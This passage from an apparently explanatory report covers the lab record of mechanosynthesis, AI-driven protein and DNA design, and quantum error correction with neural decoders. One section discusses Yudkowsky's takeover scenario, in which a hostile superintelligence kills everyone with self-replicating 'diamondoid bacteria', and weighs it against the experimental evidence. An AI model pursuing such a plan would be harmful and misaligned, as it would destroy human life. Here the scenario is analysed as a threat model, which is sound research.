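Carbon monoxide on copper doesn't help much with that question, because the molecules stay intact, the structure is flat, and it would fall apart well below room temperature. A machine part needs covalent bonds. These bonds, in which atoms share electrons, must extend above the surface as well as along it.

The tip is again the main difficulty. Sliding a molecule can leave the tip unchanged, but adding an atom to a structure means taking that atom from the tip. Alonso Perez and colleagues loaded a tip with copper by pushing it five nanometres into a copper surface, then pressed it down again to deposit atoms. They once deposited five single atoms one after another, but usually the tip soon shed a cluster. The method did let them make a compact triangle by adding an atom to a pair from above, which they could not do by sliding, because a third atom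 slid up to a pair always formed a line with it.

AI has started to help with more complicated manipulation. SciTechDaily (2024) reported that researchers at the National University of Singapore had combined a probe microscope with deep neural networks to make carbon-based quantum materials atom by atom, an approach called CARP. Other groups have used reinforcement learning to peel single molecules out of a packed layer and to turn a molecule with an electric field. These tasks are difficult for a human operator, but none of them builds a solid object bond by bond.

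The clearest progress on bonds comes from CBN Nano Technologies, an Ottawa company whose researchers include Freitas and Merkle. In *Inverted-Mode Scanning Tunneling Microscopy for Atomically Precise Fabrication*, Barrera, Thanabalasingam and colleagues (2025) dealt with the unreliable tip by swapping the roles of tip and surface. Their probe ends in a flat terrace of silicon, tens of nanometres across. The surface below it holds tall, identical molecules, each with three legs, a rigid cage and a pair of carbon atoms on top, capped with iodine. As the probe passes over a molecule, the molecule acts as the sharp tip and produces an image of the probe. The researchers build on the probe, using the molecules as tools whose structure they know because chemists made them.

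Their first experiment removed single hydrogen atoms from the silicon. A voltage of about 4 volts knocks the iodine off a molecule and exposes a very reactive carbon atom. The operator lines this carbon up with the chosen hydrogen atom and sets the voltage to zero, so no current can drive the reaction. The probe then repeatedly moves towards the molecule, pulls back and scans, going 0.05 nanometres deeper each time until the image changes. The researchers removed a single hydrogen atom in 27 of 28 trials.

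The reaction works because moving the two sides together removes an energy barrier. The team calculated that the hydrogen releases about 2 electronvolts by moving from silicon to carbon, but at a larger separation it must first overcome a barrier of about 1.2 electronvolts. That is about 3,000 times the typical thermal energy at the experiment's temperature of 4.4 kelvin, so the hydrogen stays on the silicon until the two sides are close enough for the barrier to disappear.

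Cowie, Deimert and colleagues (2026), in *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM*, then added atoms instead of removing them. They stripped two hydrogen atoms from neighbouring rows of the silicon, brought a molecule with its iodine removed up to the gap, and let its pair of carbon atoms bond to the exposed silicon. When they pulled the molecule away, its cage separated from the carbon pair, which stayed on the silicon. They repeated this with fresh molecules to draw an X from nine pairs, or 18 carbon atoms. They could also attach a second pair to the first, forming a new carbon–carbon bond and a chain of four atoms.

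| Operation | Successes | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Place a carbon pair on silicon | 184 of 197 | 93% |
| Place a second pair beside it | 71 of 73 | 97% |
| Extend one pair to a four-atom chain | 45 of 49 | 92% |
| Extend the neighbouring pair as well | 27 of 32 | 84% |

These rates are impressive for single reactions but far too low for building a machine. A sequence of all four operations would succeed about 70% of the time. At 93% per operation, completing 1,000 operations without a failure is practically impossible, and the failure rate is about seven million times what Drexler's simplest assembler could tolerate. But the instrument can inspect the site after every step, so a mistake need not ruin the work if the operator can undo it.

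A third study by the company includes a small example of such a repair. According to Biostasis' *Mechanosynthesis*, a sympathetic essay from a cryonics publication, the researchers redesigned the molecule to remove silicon atoms instead of depositing carbon. The new version worked in all 63 attempts at 4 kelvin and all 100 at 77 kelvin. When one operation left a stray silicon atom behind, the researchers found it and removed it. A hundred successes in a row are still consistent with a true failure rate of up to about 3%.

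Biostasis argues that these experiments support Drexler against Smalley on fingers, because the tools hold a reactive fragment and release it where intended. That seems right for the reactions tested. Smalley's "short list" objection is still open. So far the company has removed hydrogen and silicon, and attached carbon to silicon and to other carbon.

### The dispute over diamond

The laboratory record matters to the debate about AI risk because of a scenario in Yudkowsky's essay *AGI Ruin*. In it, a hostile superintelligence designs microscopic machines that he called "diamondoid bacteria". They would copy themselves using sunlight and elements from the air, spread around the world, and kill everyone at the same moment. Yudkowsky presented this as a lower bound on what a superintelligence could do, and said it would probably find something better.

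*Diamondoid bacteria nanobots*, by a computational physicist who writes as titotal, examines the science behind the phrase "diamondoid bacteria". Yudkowsky seems to have coined the phrase in 2021, but diamond mechanosynthesis was a real research programme, which Freitas and Merkle led through the Nanofactory Collaboration. They hoped to finish the first three of four stages by 2023 and to sell nanofactories by 2030. As far as titotal could tell, every publication on the group's list was theoretical or computational.

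One of those papers simulated a tool that would place a pair of carbon atoms on diamond. Bonding the pair to the surface was easy, but pulling it back off took less energy than releasing it from the tool. A tool that held the pair with germanium atoms failed in four out of five simulated attempts, and one that used silicon failed every time. A later simulation found that the germanium tool always worked, which titotal thought unlikely.

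The only experimental team to join the project was led by Philip Moriarty at the University of Nottingham, who had begun as a critic of the idea. He told titotal that his team spent ten months on diamond and got only "a few, poorly resolved" images. A damaged tip is fairly easy to repair on silicon, because the operator can push it into the surface until it picks up a new silicon point. Diamond is too hard for that, so the team had to move the tip to a piece of metal, repair it there and bring it back. They switched to silicon, where they used a tip to flip pairs of atoms between two positions. *Diamondoid bacteria nanobots* concluded that research on diamond mechanosynthesis was "fairly dead", though it might revive.

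The programme had continued inside a company. Damian Allis, one of CBN's researchers, joined a firm called Nanofactory Corporation in 2008, according to Somewhereville's *Frontiers of Longevity Science*. The Canadian Bank Note Company bought the firm in 2017, and it became CBN Nano Technologies. Its 2026 results supersede titotal's conclusion that nobody had got from theory to depositing carbon. The tool resembles the one in the old simulations because both hold a carbon pair with germanium.

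But Cowie and colleagues put the carbon on silicon, and titotal's narrower point about diamond still stands. Nobody has yet built even a small piece of diamond this way. The team's chains had four carbon atoms, while even adamantane, a tiny piece of diamond, has ten, joined in rings.

Defenders of Yudkowsky's scenario can also reply that his superintelligence would start with proteins that assemble themselves into the first crude machines, rather than with a microscope. If that worked, the problems with microscope tips would not matter. The scenario would then depend on getting from soft protein machines to stiff diamond ones, the transition that Jones doubted was possible.

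Titotal's history is also evidence about how far an AI could get by thinking alone. The Nanofactory Collaboration did years of calculation without foreseeing that repairing a tip on diamond would hold up the experiments. More recently, Cowie and colleagues estimated the strength of the two bonds that compete as the tool pulls away. They got 5.20 electronvolts for the bond that should break and 5.14 for the one that should hold. Those figures suggest that the carbon pair might well have stayed on the tool, but it nearly always stayed on the silicon. A fuller simulation of the whole movement gave the right outcome. An AI with better simulations could presumably avoid many failed experiments, but it would need real results to learn which simulations to trust.

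### Which obstacles software can remove

Alonso Perez, Moriarty and colleagues ask whether AI control of the microscope's tip could eventually extend atom-by-atom assembly to objects large enough to see, and they connect the question to Drexler's nanofactory. Software already does much of the operator's work, including finding molecules, planning moves and correcting for drift. Tip repair was the main job left to people at Oak Ridge, and other groups have automated versions of that too. Rashidi and Wolkow, whose work Alonso Perez and colleagues describe, used machine learning to recondition tips on silicon without human help. Microscopes that run unattended for weeks therefore look achievable with today's methods.

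Software cannot make one tip do the work of millions. Each tip in a large array would need its own height control, accurate to a small fraction of an atom's width. AI could help design the array, but somebody would still have to manufacture it. The tools in the Ottawa experiments are also molecules that work only once, each either giving up its carbon or taking a hydrogen atom. At two carbon atoms per molecule, building a machine of 20 million carbon atoms would use up at least 10 million tool molecules. A nanofactory would have to reload its tools automatically, which those experiments did not attempt.

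The need for a vacuum is less of a problem, since Drexler's factory would also operate in one. The need for cold is more serious. Most of these experiments ran within ten degrees of absolute zero, where molecules stay put and the instrument is steady, but Drexler designed his machines for room temperature. Removing silicon at 77 kelvin, the temperature of liquid nitrogen, is a step toward that.

More intelligence would probably help most by adding to the short list of reactions. The silicon-removing tool came from changing the cage's central atom and shortening its legs, and an AI could search many thousands of such changes in simulation. Chemists would still have to synthesise the promising molecules, and a person or program would have to test each one with a microscope that approaches 0.05 nanometres closer each time and rescans after every step.

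## Designed proteins and DNA as a route to molecular machines

A microscope tip works on one structure at a time, whereas a living cell contains thousands or millions of molecular machines, many of which assemble themselves. Drexler's first plan for molecular manufacturing, which predates the assembler and the nanofactory, therefore started with proteins. Protein design is also the part of nanotechnology that AI has changed most.

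### What a ribosome can and cannot make

A ribosome is the machine that builds a cell's proteins. A protein is a chain of amino acids, small molecules of which cells mostly use 20 kinds, and their order determines the shape into which the chain folds. The ribosome gets that order from messenger RNA, a working copy of a gene, in which every three chemical "letters" specify one amino acid. It adds each one in a cycle:

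1. A carrier molecule, transfer RNA, brings an amino acid to the ribosome.
2. Three letters on the carrier meet the next three on the messenger. If they don't pair up, the carrier usually drifts away and another takes its place.
3. If they do pair up, the ribosome bonds the growing chain to the new amino acid.
4. The messenger moves along by three letters, and the cycle starts again.

A ribosome in the bacterium *E. coli* adds about 17 to 20 amino acids a second under good conditions, according to *Simultaneous Binding of Multiple EF-Tu Copies to Translating Ribosomes*. Each amino acid contributes about 16 atoms to the chain. At that rate, one ribosome could link more atoms in a day than a microscope tip placing one atom a minute could in 38 years.

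The ribosome's accuracy is less impressive. It inserts a wrong amino acid about once in every 1,000 to 10,000 additions, according to *D-stem mutation in an essential tRNA increases translation speed*. Some mutant bacteria have more accurate ribosomes, but they make protein and grow more slowly. *Protein aggregation as a bistable switch in bacterial cell fate* cites a model in which 20–23% of new proteins contain at least one mistake. The robot arm in *Nanosystems* would work about 50,000 times faster than the ribosome and make at least 100 billion times fewer errors per operation.

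Other molecular machines do much better than the ribosome. Some cells copy DNA with only about one mistake in 10¹¹ letters, as Drexler noted in *Molecular engineering* (1981). A machine can reach such rates by checking its work:

final error rate ≈ error rate of assembly × share of errors that the check misses

If assembly goes wrong once in 10,000 times and the check misses one error in 10,000, only one error in 100 million remains.

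The limits on materials are more serious. A ribosome makes only chains of amino acids. Other machinery in living things produces wood, bone and shell, but as Smalley pointed out, enzymes need water and cannot make steel or silicon crystals. Most enzymes also need moderate temperatures. Weak attractions hold a folded protein in shape, so it is hundreds of times less stiff than diamond and would jitter too much to do a nanofactory's work.

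Drexler argued that the absence of something from nature is poor evidence that physics forbids it, because evolution has to reach every design through small steps. He wrote that treating such absence as proof of impossibility would also rule out technology based on the wheel.

### From proteins to harder machines

In 1981 nobody could predict how a natural protein would fold, but Drexler thought protein design didn't have to wait until somebody could, because the engineer's task was easier than the scientist's. Engineers can pick sequences that fold predictably, while scientists have to explain every protein that evolution produced, including ones that barely hold together. There are about 10¹³⁰⁰ possible chains of 1,000 amino acids, so even if only one in 10⁷⁰⁰ folded predictably, engineers would still have about 10⁶⁰⁰ to choose from.

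By 1988 he could cite alpha-4, a small protein that chemists had designed from scratch and that was more than twice as stable as typical natural proteins of its size. Predicting how proteins fold was still an unsolved problem.

The 1981 paper then proposed designing proteins that would assemble themselves into machines in water, as the more than 50 proteins in a ribosome can do in a test tube. These machines would hold reactive molecules in chosen positions and use them to build "a second generation of molecular machinery" from compact solids with strong bonds in all three dimensions. This second generation would not need water, so it could work at very high or low temperatures and use much more reactive ingredients. The building blocks can be larger than single atoms, and Drexler's 2015 talk *Integrated nanosystems for directed assembly of diverse atomically precise building blocks* presented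 positioning devices as platforms for a growing range of components and reactions.

In a recent essay, *AI has unblocked progress toward generative nanotechnologies*, Drexler writes that deep learning has removed the obstacle that held up this plan for 40 years. He also warns that "the chain of required developments remains long" and runs through several more generations of materials and devices. The paper and the essay together imply at least five links:

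1. Engineers design proteins that fold into the shapes they want.
2. They fit many proteins together into a machine with moving parts, a source of power and a means of control.
3. The machine holds a reactive building block against a chosen site until the two bond.
4. The blocks join into a material much stiffer than protein, although the work still takes place in water.
5. Parts made of that material form a better machine, which can leave the water and make something stiffer still. Engineers repeat this until they can work with materials like diamond.

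Drexler gives no dates. He expects design to limit progress again at later stages, and the pace to depend on AI. He also advises against overemphasizing nanotechnology, because more ordinary advances in robotics and automated research would have broadly similar implications.

### How AI designs a protein

A chain of only 100 amino acids can have 20¹⁰⁰, or about 10¹³⁰, different sequences, so nobody can find a good one by trying them all. Ai, Arnold and colleagues (2026), in *Protein engineering*, a survey of the whole field, describe how designers now break up the search. The usual procedure has five steps:

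1. The designer states a requirement, such as a molecule to bind or a set of reactive groups to hold in place.
2. A diffusion model generates a backbone, which is the path of the chain through space. Researchers train such a model by adding random noise to known protein structures and having the network learn to remove it. It can then start from pure noise and produce a new structure that meets the requirement.
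3. Another network proposes sequences that are likely to fold into that backbone.
4. A structure predictor calculates the shape of each sequence. The designer discards any whose predicted shape differs from the intended one.
5. A laboratory makes genes for the best candidates and puts them into bacteria, which produce the proteins for testing.

The standard tools for these steps, AlphaFold for prediction, RFdiffusion for backbones and ProteinMPNN for sequences, appeared between 2021 and 2023.

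A design that looks good on the computer can still fail because bacteria make too little of the protein, or because the protein clumps or folds wrongly. According to *Evaluating zero‐shot prediction of monomeric protein design success*, proteins built from helices succeed more often than those with many flat sheets, and proteins that perform a function are harder to design than those that only hold a shape. Ai and colleagues add that the predictor's confidence in a design does not indicate how strongly the protein will bind its target.

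### Enzymes that work at the first attempt

Enzymes are the closest thing in biology to Drexler's positioning machines, because they speed up reactions partly by holding molecules in the right arrangement. Designed enzymes used to be weak catalysts, and researchers had to improve them through repeated rounds of mutation and selection. In *Computational enzyme design by catalytic motif scaffolding*, Braun, Tripp and colleagues (2025) tried to design enzymes that didn't need those rounds.

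They took four amino acids that together break a particular bond between two carbon atoms, from an artificial enzyme that others had already improved in this way. The team's program, Riff-Diff, attaches each amino acid to a short piece of helix, searches for arrangements in which the pieces don't collide, and uses a diffusion model to build a complete protein around them. An extra helix fills the space where the target molecule has to enter, and the program deletes it afterwards to leave an open pocket. The program then alternates between choosing sequences and predicting their structures. The researchers ranked the designs mainly by how accurately each one held the four amino acids in position.

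The team ordered 36 designs and produced 35. All 35 were soluble, and 32 sped up the reaction. The best made it about five million times faster, and all but one stayed folded above 90 °C, so designed proteins depend less on moderate temperatures than most natural ones do.

The count of 32 overstates the method's success, though. One of the four amino acids, a lysine, can speed up this reaction without the other three if it sits in a water-repelling pocket. Twenty-two designs were no faster than a lone lysine could be, so the careful placement of the other amino acids may have added little. Seven designs were faster than a lone lysine could be.

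Even the fastest design took about 28 seconds to process one molecule. On a standard measure of efficiency, which combines speed with how readily an enzyme binds its target, the highest score the paper highlights is 290. Ai and colleagues give 125,000 as the median for natural enzymes. After further optimisation, some enzymes designed for another test reaction, the Kemp elimination, now do about as well as natural ones. But chemists have studied that reaction for years, and according to *Bridging Algorithms and Biocatalysis*, design works best where researchers already know the active site and the reaction in detail. A machine that builds a new material would probably need less familiar reactions.

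### Movement is harder than shape

Designers have had more success with large static structures. Proteins with matching surfaces can self-assemble into hollow cages shaped like cubes or icosahedra. Ai and colleagues report that machine learning has markedly raised the success rate. A few recent cages change shape when they bind a particular molecule.

Rosetta Commons' *De-novo design of a random protein walker* (2025) describes six designed proteins that move along a designed protein fibre. Their feet repeatedly bind to the fibre and let go, and the versions with more feet move faster. Electron microscope images confirmed that the fibre and walkers had the intended structures. But the walkers move back and forth at random, so they could not carry a part to a chosen place.

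In July 2026, Nilsson, Robertson and colleagues reported a protein walker whose direction can be controlled, in *Clocked stepping of an artificial protein walker along a DNA track*. The protein, called Tumbleweed, has three legs. Each foot is a bacterial protein that binds a specific DNA sequence only when a specific chemical is present. The three chemicals are tryptophan, cobalt and the compound SAM. The track is a piece of DNA with the matching sites in a fixed order. A device washes the walker with two of the three chemicals at a time and changes the pair every seven seconds. At each change, one foot lets go, and random motion swings a free foot to the next site, where it binds. Each step covers 16 nanometres, and reversing the order of the chemicals makes the protein walk the other way.

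To follow the steps, the researchers put fluorescent dyes on one foot and on both ends of a short track, then recorded the colours of hundreds of single walkers. Individual walkers took up to 11 steps. The labelled foot landed on the intended site 65% of the time and on a more distant one 35%. In a computer model using those rates, the walker averages about 1.2 nanometres a second on a long track and falls off after three to six steps. Kinesin, a natural motor that carries cargo inside cells, moves at several hundred nanometres a second.

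Some artificial motors need no outside control. Ai and colleagues describe the Lawnmower, a hub covered in protein-cutting enzymes that moves across a "lawn" of short protein chains by cutting them. It reaches 80 nanometres a second, but it only tends to move towards uncut chains and follows no set course.

Tumbleweed owes little to AI design. Its makers combined natural and designed parts whose behaviour they already knew, and wrote that this approach circumvents "fundamental limitations in current protein design capabilities", above all the difficulty of designing proteins that move as required. *De Novo Design of Light-Powered Protein Motor Domains* (2025), a University of Washington thesis, explains that protein machines are hard to design because the designer must make one protein stable in several shapes, supply it with energy and coordinate its parts. It tackles only one component,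 a protein switch that turns light into movement.

### DNA origami

Drexler wrote in 1981 that if protein design proved intractable, engineers could start from another chain molecule that folds predictably. DNA has turned out to be such a molecule, because its four bases pair by a simple rule, A with T and C with G.

In 2006 Paul Rothemund of the California Institute of Technology introduced DNA origami, which uses this rule. It usually starts with a single strand of about 7,249 bases, called the scaffold. More than 200 short "staple" strands each match separate stretches of the scaffold and pull them together, as *DNA Origami and Its Applications in Synthetic Biology* explains. Researchers mix the strands, heat them and let them cool, and the strands fold into the planned shape.

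A typical flat DNA origami is about 100 nanometres across and weighs about 5,000 kilodaltons, according to *Advances in programmable DNA nanostructures enabling stimuli-responsive drug delivery and multimodal biosensing*. A milligram therefore contains about 120 trillion copies. They all form at once, so this method doesn't need the vast array of tips that the microscope would.

Software now does most of the design. *DNA Origami Pushes Nanotechnology Toward Smarter Medicine and Electronics* (Dam, 2026) describes a program that takes a three-dimensional shape, finds a continuous route through it for the scaffold strand, and generates the staple strands. Another program predicts the shape the DNA will take in solution. Researchers have also made DNA boxes that open in response to a chemical key, and structures that hold proteins or metal particles at chosen points.

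The remaining problems are mostly physical. Heat separates the strands, and most origami needs salty water. The length of the scaffold limits the size of each piece, so larger objects require joining several pieces. *Advanced Nucleic Acid Architectures* gives the example of four quarter-rings that link into a ring with an inner diameter of 120 nanometres.

Each extra part also lowers the yield of perfect copies. If each of 200 staples had a 99% chance of being in place, only 13% of origami copies would be complete, and about one ring in 3,000 would have four complete quarters. A missing staple may not matter in a simple frame, but it could disable a machine if that staple held a working part.

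DNA is also a coarse material. The double helix is about 2 nanometres wide, whereas Drexler's machines must position molecules to within about 0.1 nanometres. DNA may serve best as a framework for proteins. Nilsson and colleagues suggest that stiff DNA origami tubes could replace Tumbleweed's flexible track and reduce misplaced steps.

### Was design the bottleneck?

DNA origami is some evidence against Drexler's claim that design held the field back. DNA has been fairly easy to design for two decades, with little help from AI, yet nobody has used it to start the chain of ever stiffer machines. But DNA is a poorer material than protein, with four similar building blocks instead of 20 varied ones, so its record doesn't settle whether design was the main obstacle.

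Design was clearly the bottleneck for proteins that only have to hold a shape, and AI has largely removed it. Better design also saves laboratory work. Braun and colleagues found several good enzymes by testing only 36 designs. But AI needed experimental data as well as reasoning to achieve this. Ai and colleagues credit the combination of machine learning with vast databases of sequences and structures. Experimenters had spent about 50 years measuring those structures before AlphaFold learned from them.

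No comparable data exist for how proteins move. Most measured structures come from crystals and show a protein in a single position, so a network trained on them learns little about its movement. Design is still a bottleneck for motors, as Drexler would expect, but AI may not be able to drive progress until researchers measure many more moving proteins or simulations become good enough to replace the measurements.

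Chemists can add artificial amino acids to proteins, which would give a positioning machine more kinds of reactive group to work with. But Ai and colleagues point out that such proteins also lack the huge datasets behind today's design tools. They are harder to make, too. A chemist can build a protein from almost any ingredients without a ribosome, but the standard method becomes uneconomic beyond 60 to 80 amino acids, and longer chains require joining separate pieces. The longest single chain that chemists have fully synthesised has 472 amino acids.

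Making and testing proteins causes delays even with ordinary ingredients. Tumbleweed consists of two proteins that researchers make separately and then join. A litre of bacterial culture yielded only about 0.3 milligrams of one of them, which is plenty for watching single molecules but very little for making a material. The protein-pore specialists who contributed to the survey by Ai and colleagues think AI will reach its full potential in their field only with faster ways to test designs.

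Some of the delay may reflect what people have chosen to work on. Most protein engineers design only drugs and enzymes, according to the *universal fabricators thesis*, a plan from the British government research agency ARIA. The agency wants to use the same tools to make materials for electronics, energy and infrastructure. Large numbers of AI systems doing research could help with neglected work like this even if they were no better than today's experts.

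The transition from protein to a stiffer material is still the largest gap. In 1981 Drexler wrote that anyone who denied his conclusion had to claim that protein design would remain infeasible, that complex machines cannot be made of proteins, or that protein machines cannot build a second generation. Protein design now works, and Tumbleweed is modest evidence that useful machines can be made of proteins. Nobody has shown a protein machine building parts for a machine made of a stiffer material.

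The later stages might be easier for AI to design than proteins. A stiff solid has far fewer possible shapes than a floppy chain, and Drexler thinks existing simulation software can easily model the machinery. But engineers would first need a building block that a protein can hold in water, and a reaction that joins these blocks into a stiff solid without joining them at random in the surrounding liquid.

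## Building a large quantum computer: error correction and what AI adds

Unlike molecular factories, small quantum computers already exist, and the main obstacle to building larger ones is their qubits' error rate. The physicist John Preskill's *Quantum computing in the second quantum century* (Quantum Frontiers, 2025) describes superconducting machines from IBM and Google with over 100 qubits and close to one error per 1,000 two-qubit operations.

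Troyer, Nayak and Martinis (2026), in *Scalable logical qubits*, estimate that useful work starts at about 100 qubits with one error in 10¹⁰ operations. They estimate that the most demanding calculations, such as breaking codes, need over 1,000 qubits with one error in 10¹⁵ operations. They don't expect individual qubits to become that reliable, so a large machine has to correct its errors while it runs.

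### Why qubits fail

An ordinary memory cell resists noise because its circuit keeps pushing the voltage back towards the level for 0 or 1. A qubit can't be protected this way because every combination of 0 and 1 is a valid state. A small error turns one valid state into another, and measuring the qubit to check for the error would destroy the combination.

Errors have several causes. On Google's Willow chip, a qubit loses its energy after about 68 microseconds on average (Google Quantum AI and collaborators, 2024, *Quantum error correction below the surface code threshold*). A control pulse that is slightly too strong changes the weights *a* and *b* by the wrong amount. Stray fields can flip the sign of *b* relative to *a*, which doesn't affect an immediate measurement but disrupts the cancellation that quantum algorithms rely on.

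Qubits can also leak into states other than 0 and 1. The barium ions that Lavasani, Reed and colleagues (2026) used in *Quantum error correction well below the color code threshold* have six more energy levels close to the two that serve as the qubit. An ion that leaks into one of those six spreads errors to every qubit it interacts with.

### Finding errors without reading the data

A simple code uses three qubits to protect one. It puts the weight *a* on the string 000 and the weight *b* on 111. The three qubits share this single state rather than each holding a copy of the original qubit, which quantum mechanics forbids. Extra qubits then test whether the first and second qubits match, and whether the second and third match.

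Suppose the first qubit flips. The weight *a* is now on 100 and *b* is on 011. In both strings the first two qubits differ and the last two match, so the tests identify the flipped qubit and the computer can flip it back. Because both strings give the same results, the tests reveal nothing about *a* or *b* and leave the combination intact.

The same tests also handle partial errors. If a faulty pulse flips a qubit only slightly, the state is mostly correct, with a small weight on the flipped version. Running the test leaves only one of the two. Usually the correct state remains, but occasionally the error becomes a complete flip, which the computer can correct.

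The three-qubit code can't detect a change in the sign of *b*. The surface code, the most common design for flat chips, detects both flips and sign changes. It stores one logical qubit in a grid of *d* × *d* data qubits, with *d*² − 1 measuring qubits between them. Each measuring qubit repeatedly tests a group of up to four neighbouring data qubits. Half of the measuring qubits test for flips and half for sign changes. An ordinary program called a decoder works out which errors most likely caused the test results.

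The code's distance, *d*, is the smallest number of physical errors that can change the logical qubit without triggering any test. A code of distance 7 can correct any three errors.

### How many qubits one reliable qubit needs

A larger patch can correct more errors, but it also has more parts that can fail. Whether it helps depends on the physical error rate *p*. Below a threshold, *p*ₜₕ, the extra correction outweighs the extra errors. In simulations of the surface code, *Real-Time Quantum Error Correction System Stack* (2026) finds a threshold of about 0.7–0.8%. The logical error rate ε then follows an approximate rule:

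ε ∝ (*p* ÷ *p*ₜₕ)^((*d* + 1)/2)

Increasing *d* by two therefore always divides the logical error by the same factor, Λ = *p*ₜₕ ÷ *p*. The code uses 2*d*² − 1 physical qubits.

Google's 2024 experiment was the first to get clearly below the threshold. Its distance-7 patch had an error rate of 0.143% per 1.1-microsecond cycle of tests, and Λ was 2.14. The logical qubit lasted 2.4 times as long as the best physical qubit in it.

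To get from 0.143% to one error in 10¹², the error rate has to fall by a factor of about 1.4 billion. If each step divides the rate by 2.14, this takes 28 steps, because 2.14²⁸ is about 1.8 billion. Each step adds two to the distance, so the patch needs a distance of 63 and about 7,900 physical qubits. With a Λ of 10 and the same starting point, ten steps would be enough, for a distance of 27 and about 1,460 qubits.

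Even that second figure is too pessimistic, because better qubits would also lower the error at distance 7, to about 3 in a million by the rule above. The patch would then need a distance of only 21, or about 880 qubits. Improving the physical qubits about fivefold would therefore reduce the number needed for each logical qubit by a factor of nine.

The rule also makes sudden progress plausible, because a small improvement in Λ compounds with every step. In *Quantum Error Correction goes FOOM*, Gidney (2025) recalls that in 2014 nine qubits protected one classical bit for only about 100 microseconds. He expects the best achievable qubit quality to improve drastically within a few years.

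### What the machines of 2026 have done

Researchers use the term "logical qubit" for very different achievements. Troyer and colleagues, who work at Microsoft and the hardware company Qolab, propose four conditions for a logical qubit that could scale up:

- Error correction runs repeatedly throughout the computation.
- The qubit supports every kind of operation, with a decoder fast enough to steer the program as it runs.
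- Errors fall predictably as the code gets larger.
- There is a credible way to run hundreds or thousands of such qubits at once.

An experiment by IBM and the University of Chicago did well on the number of qubits but did not meet the first condition. In *Sampling hard circuits with verifiably high fidelity*, Martiel, Chung and colleagues (2026) encoded a 64-qubit computation in 76 physical qubits. The task was to draw random strings from the output of a scrambled circuit, a benchmark with no practical use. The team used the 12 extra qubits to detect errors and discarded every run in which they found one, keeping about one run in 2,600. The quantum state in those remaining runs had a fidelity of at least 0.349, where 1 would be a perfect match to the intended state.

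Throwing away bad runs works only for short computations. If errors kept occurring at the same rate, a computation twice as long would leave about one good run in 7 million, and one ten times as long would leave one in 10³⁴. Martiel and colleagues accept that they will need error correction to run much longer computations.

The first version of IBM's experiment used 70 encoded qubits in a line and took 16 minutes. Manabe, Gu and Pan (2026), in *Classical Simulation and Design Frontiers for IBM's Doped Clifford Sampling Experiment*, found a shortcut that let 256 ordinary H100 chips compute the probabilities of all its published outputs in 37 minutes. This removed most of the claimed advantage, but it confirmed that the quantum machine was about as accurate as IBM estimated. IBM then connected the qubits in a ring, which blocks the shortcut.

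The best error rates come from Quantinuum's Helios machine. *Computing with many encoded logical qubits beyond break-even* (2026) describes its 98 qubits, each a barium ion that electric fields move around a chip. Any two ions can therefore be brought together. Lavasani and colleagues used a colour code, which uses a different pattern of tests from the surface code and needs fewer qubits for the same distance. They stored a logical qubit for 20 cycles and counted how often it came out wrong.

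| Distance | Physical qubits | Runs | Failures | Error per cycle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 13 | 15,840 | 178 | 5.5 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 5 | 37 | 21,600 | 17 | 3.8 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 7 | 73 | 29,000 | 3 | 5 × 10⁻⁶ |

These results give a Λ of about 12. If that value held at larger distances, a logical qubit with one error in 10¹² would need a distance of 21 and about 660 ions, compared with 7,900 qubits at Willow's 2024 performance. This is a long extrapolation from three data points, and the last point is based on three failures.

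Helios clearly met the third condition, but only partly met the second. The team did the decoding after the runs finished. They also tested operations between logical qubits, and at distance 5 these failed about 7 times in 100,000. But the tests used only Clifford gates, a limited set that an ordinary computer can simulate efficiently. Testing two distance-7 logical qubits together would take 146 ions, more than Helios has.

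Quantinuum tested live decoding in another experiment. *Quantinuum Demonstrates Real-Time GPU Decoding During Quantum Computation* (Ur Rehman, 2026) reproduces the company's announcement. The computation used a full set of gates and reached seven points where the next operation depended on a measurement. Each time, a decoder running on Nvidia hardware corrected the result quickly enough for the machine to continue. The experiment used two codes, one of which encoded eight logical qubits in 30 ions.

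In a separate test, the decoder cut the error rate per layer of operations from 10.79% to 0.719%. At that rate, about half of all runs would still fail within 100 layers, while useful programs need billions of operations. No experiment has yet combined Helios's best error rate with live decoding and a full set of gates.

A third type of machine holds uncharged atoms in focused laser beams. Preskill notes that these neutral-atom processors have many qubits. Designers can move the atoms next to one another, as they can with ions, so they can use codes that connect distant qubits and fit more logical qubits into the same number of atoms. *A scalable and real-time neural decoder for topological quantum codes* (Senior, Edlich and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which neutral atoms also made fewer logical errors as the code grew. The main weakness of neutral-atom processors is speed, because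 a cycle takes about a millisecond.

Industry schedules are optimistic. Ars Technica's *Sooner than expected?* (2026) reports a promise of useful, error-corrected computing as early as 2028 and calls that date "remarkably soon".

### Neural networks as decoders

AI has contributed more to decoding than to any other part of error correction. The decoder has to be accurate, because each wrong guess adds an error, and it has to keep up with the quantum computer. If it falls behind, the program must pause before any operation that depends on a corrected result. The qubits still need testing during the pause, which produces more data and makes the next pause longer.

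AlphaQubit, a neural network decoder from Google, was trained first on simulated errors and then on real data. On the 2024 Willow experiment, it achieved an error rate of 0.143% per cycle and a Λ of 2.14, compared with 0.171% and 2.04 for the best conventional decoder in that experiment. By the calculation above, the conventional decoder would need about 9,000 physical qubits to reach one error in 10¹². AlphaQubit would need about 12% fewer, but it was too slow to decode in real time.

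Its successor, AlphaQubit 2, mainly improves speed. Senior and colleagues report that it is about as accurate as the original on the Willow data. At distance 11, the full version is 9.6 times faster than the original, and a smaller real-time version is about six times faster than the full version. The real-time version takes less than a microsecond per cycle up to distance 11, which is fast enough for superconducting qubits, but at that distance it makes about twice as many errors as the full version.

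Distance 11 is well short of the 21 to 63 in the examples above. In simulations that assume better hardware than Google had, the full version can handle distance 23 with fewer than one error in 10¹⁰ cycles, but it is too slow for superconducting qubits. One possible way to reach the needed speed is to split the work. *Learning to Decode in Parallel* (2026) describes a network that decodes separate stretches of the data at the same time and gives answers that can be combined directly.

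Neural decoders don't always outperform conventional ones. Lavasani and colleagues tested two of each on the Helios data. At distance 5, the neural decoders left 29 and 37 failures, while the conventional ones left 17 and 18. One of the conventional decoders was also fast enough to keep up with Helios, whose cycles are much slower than Willow's. AI decoding is therefore more valuable for superconducting chips than for trapped ions.

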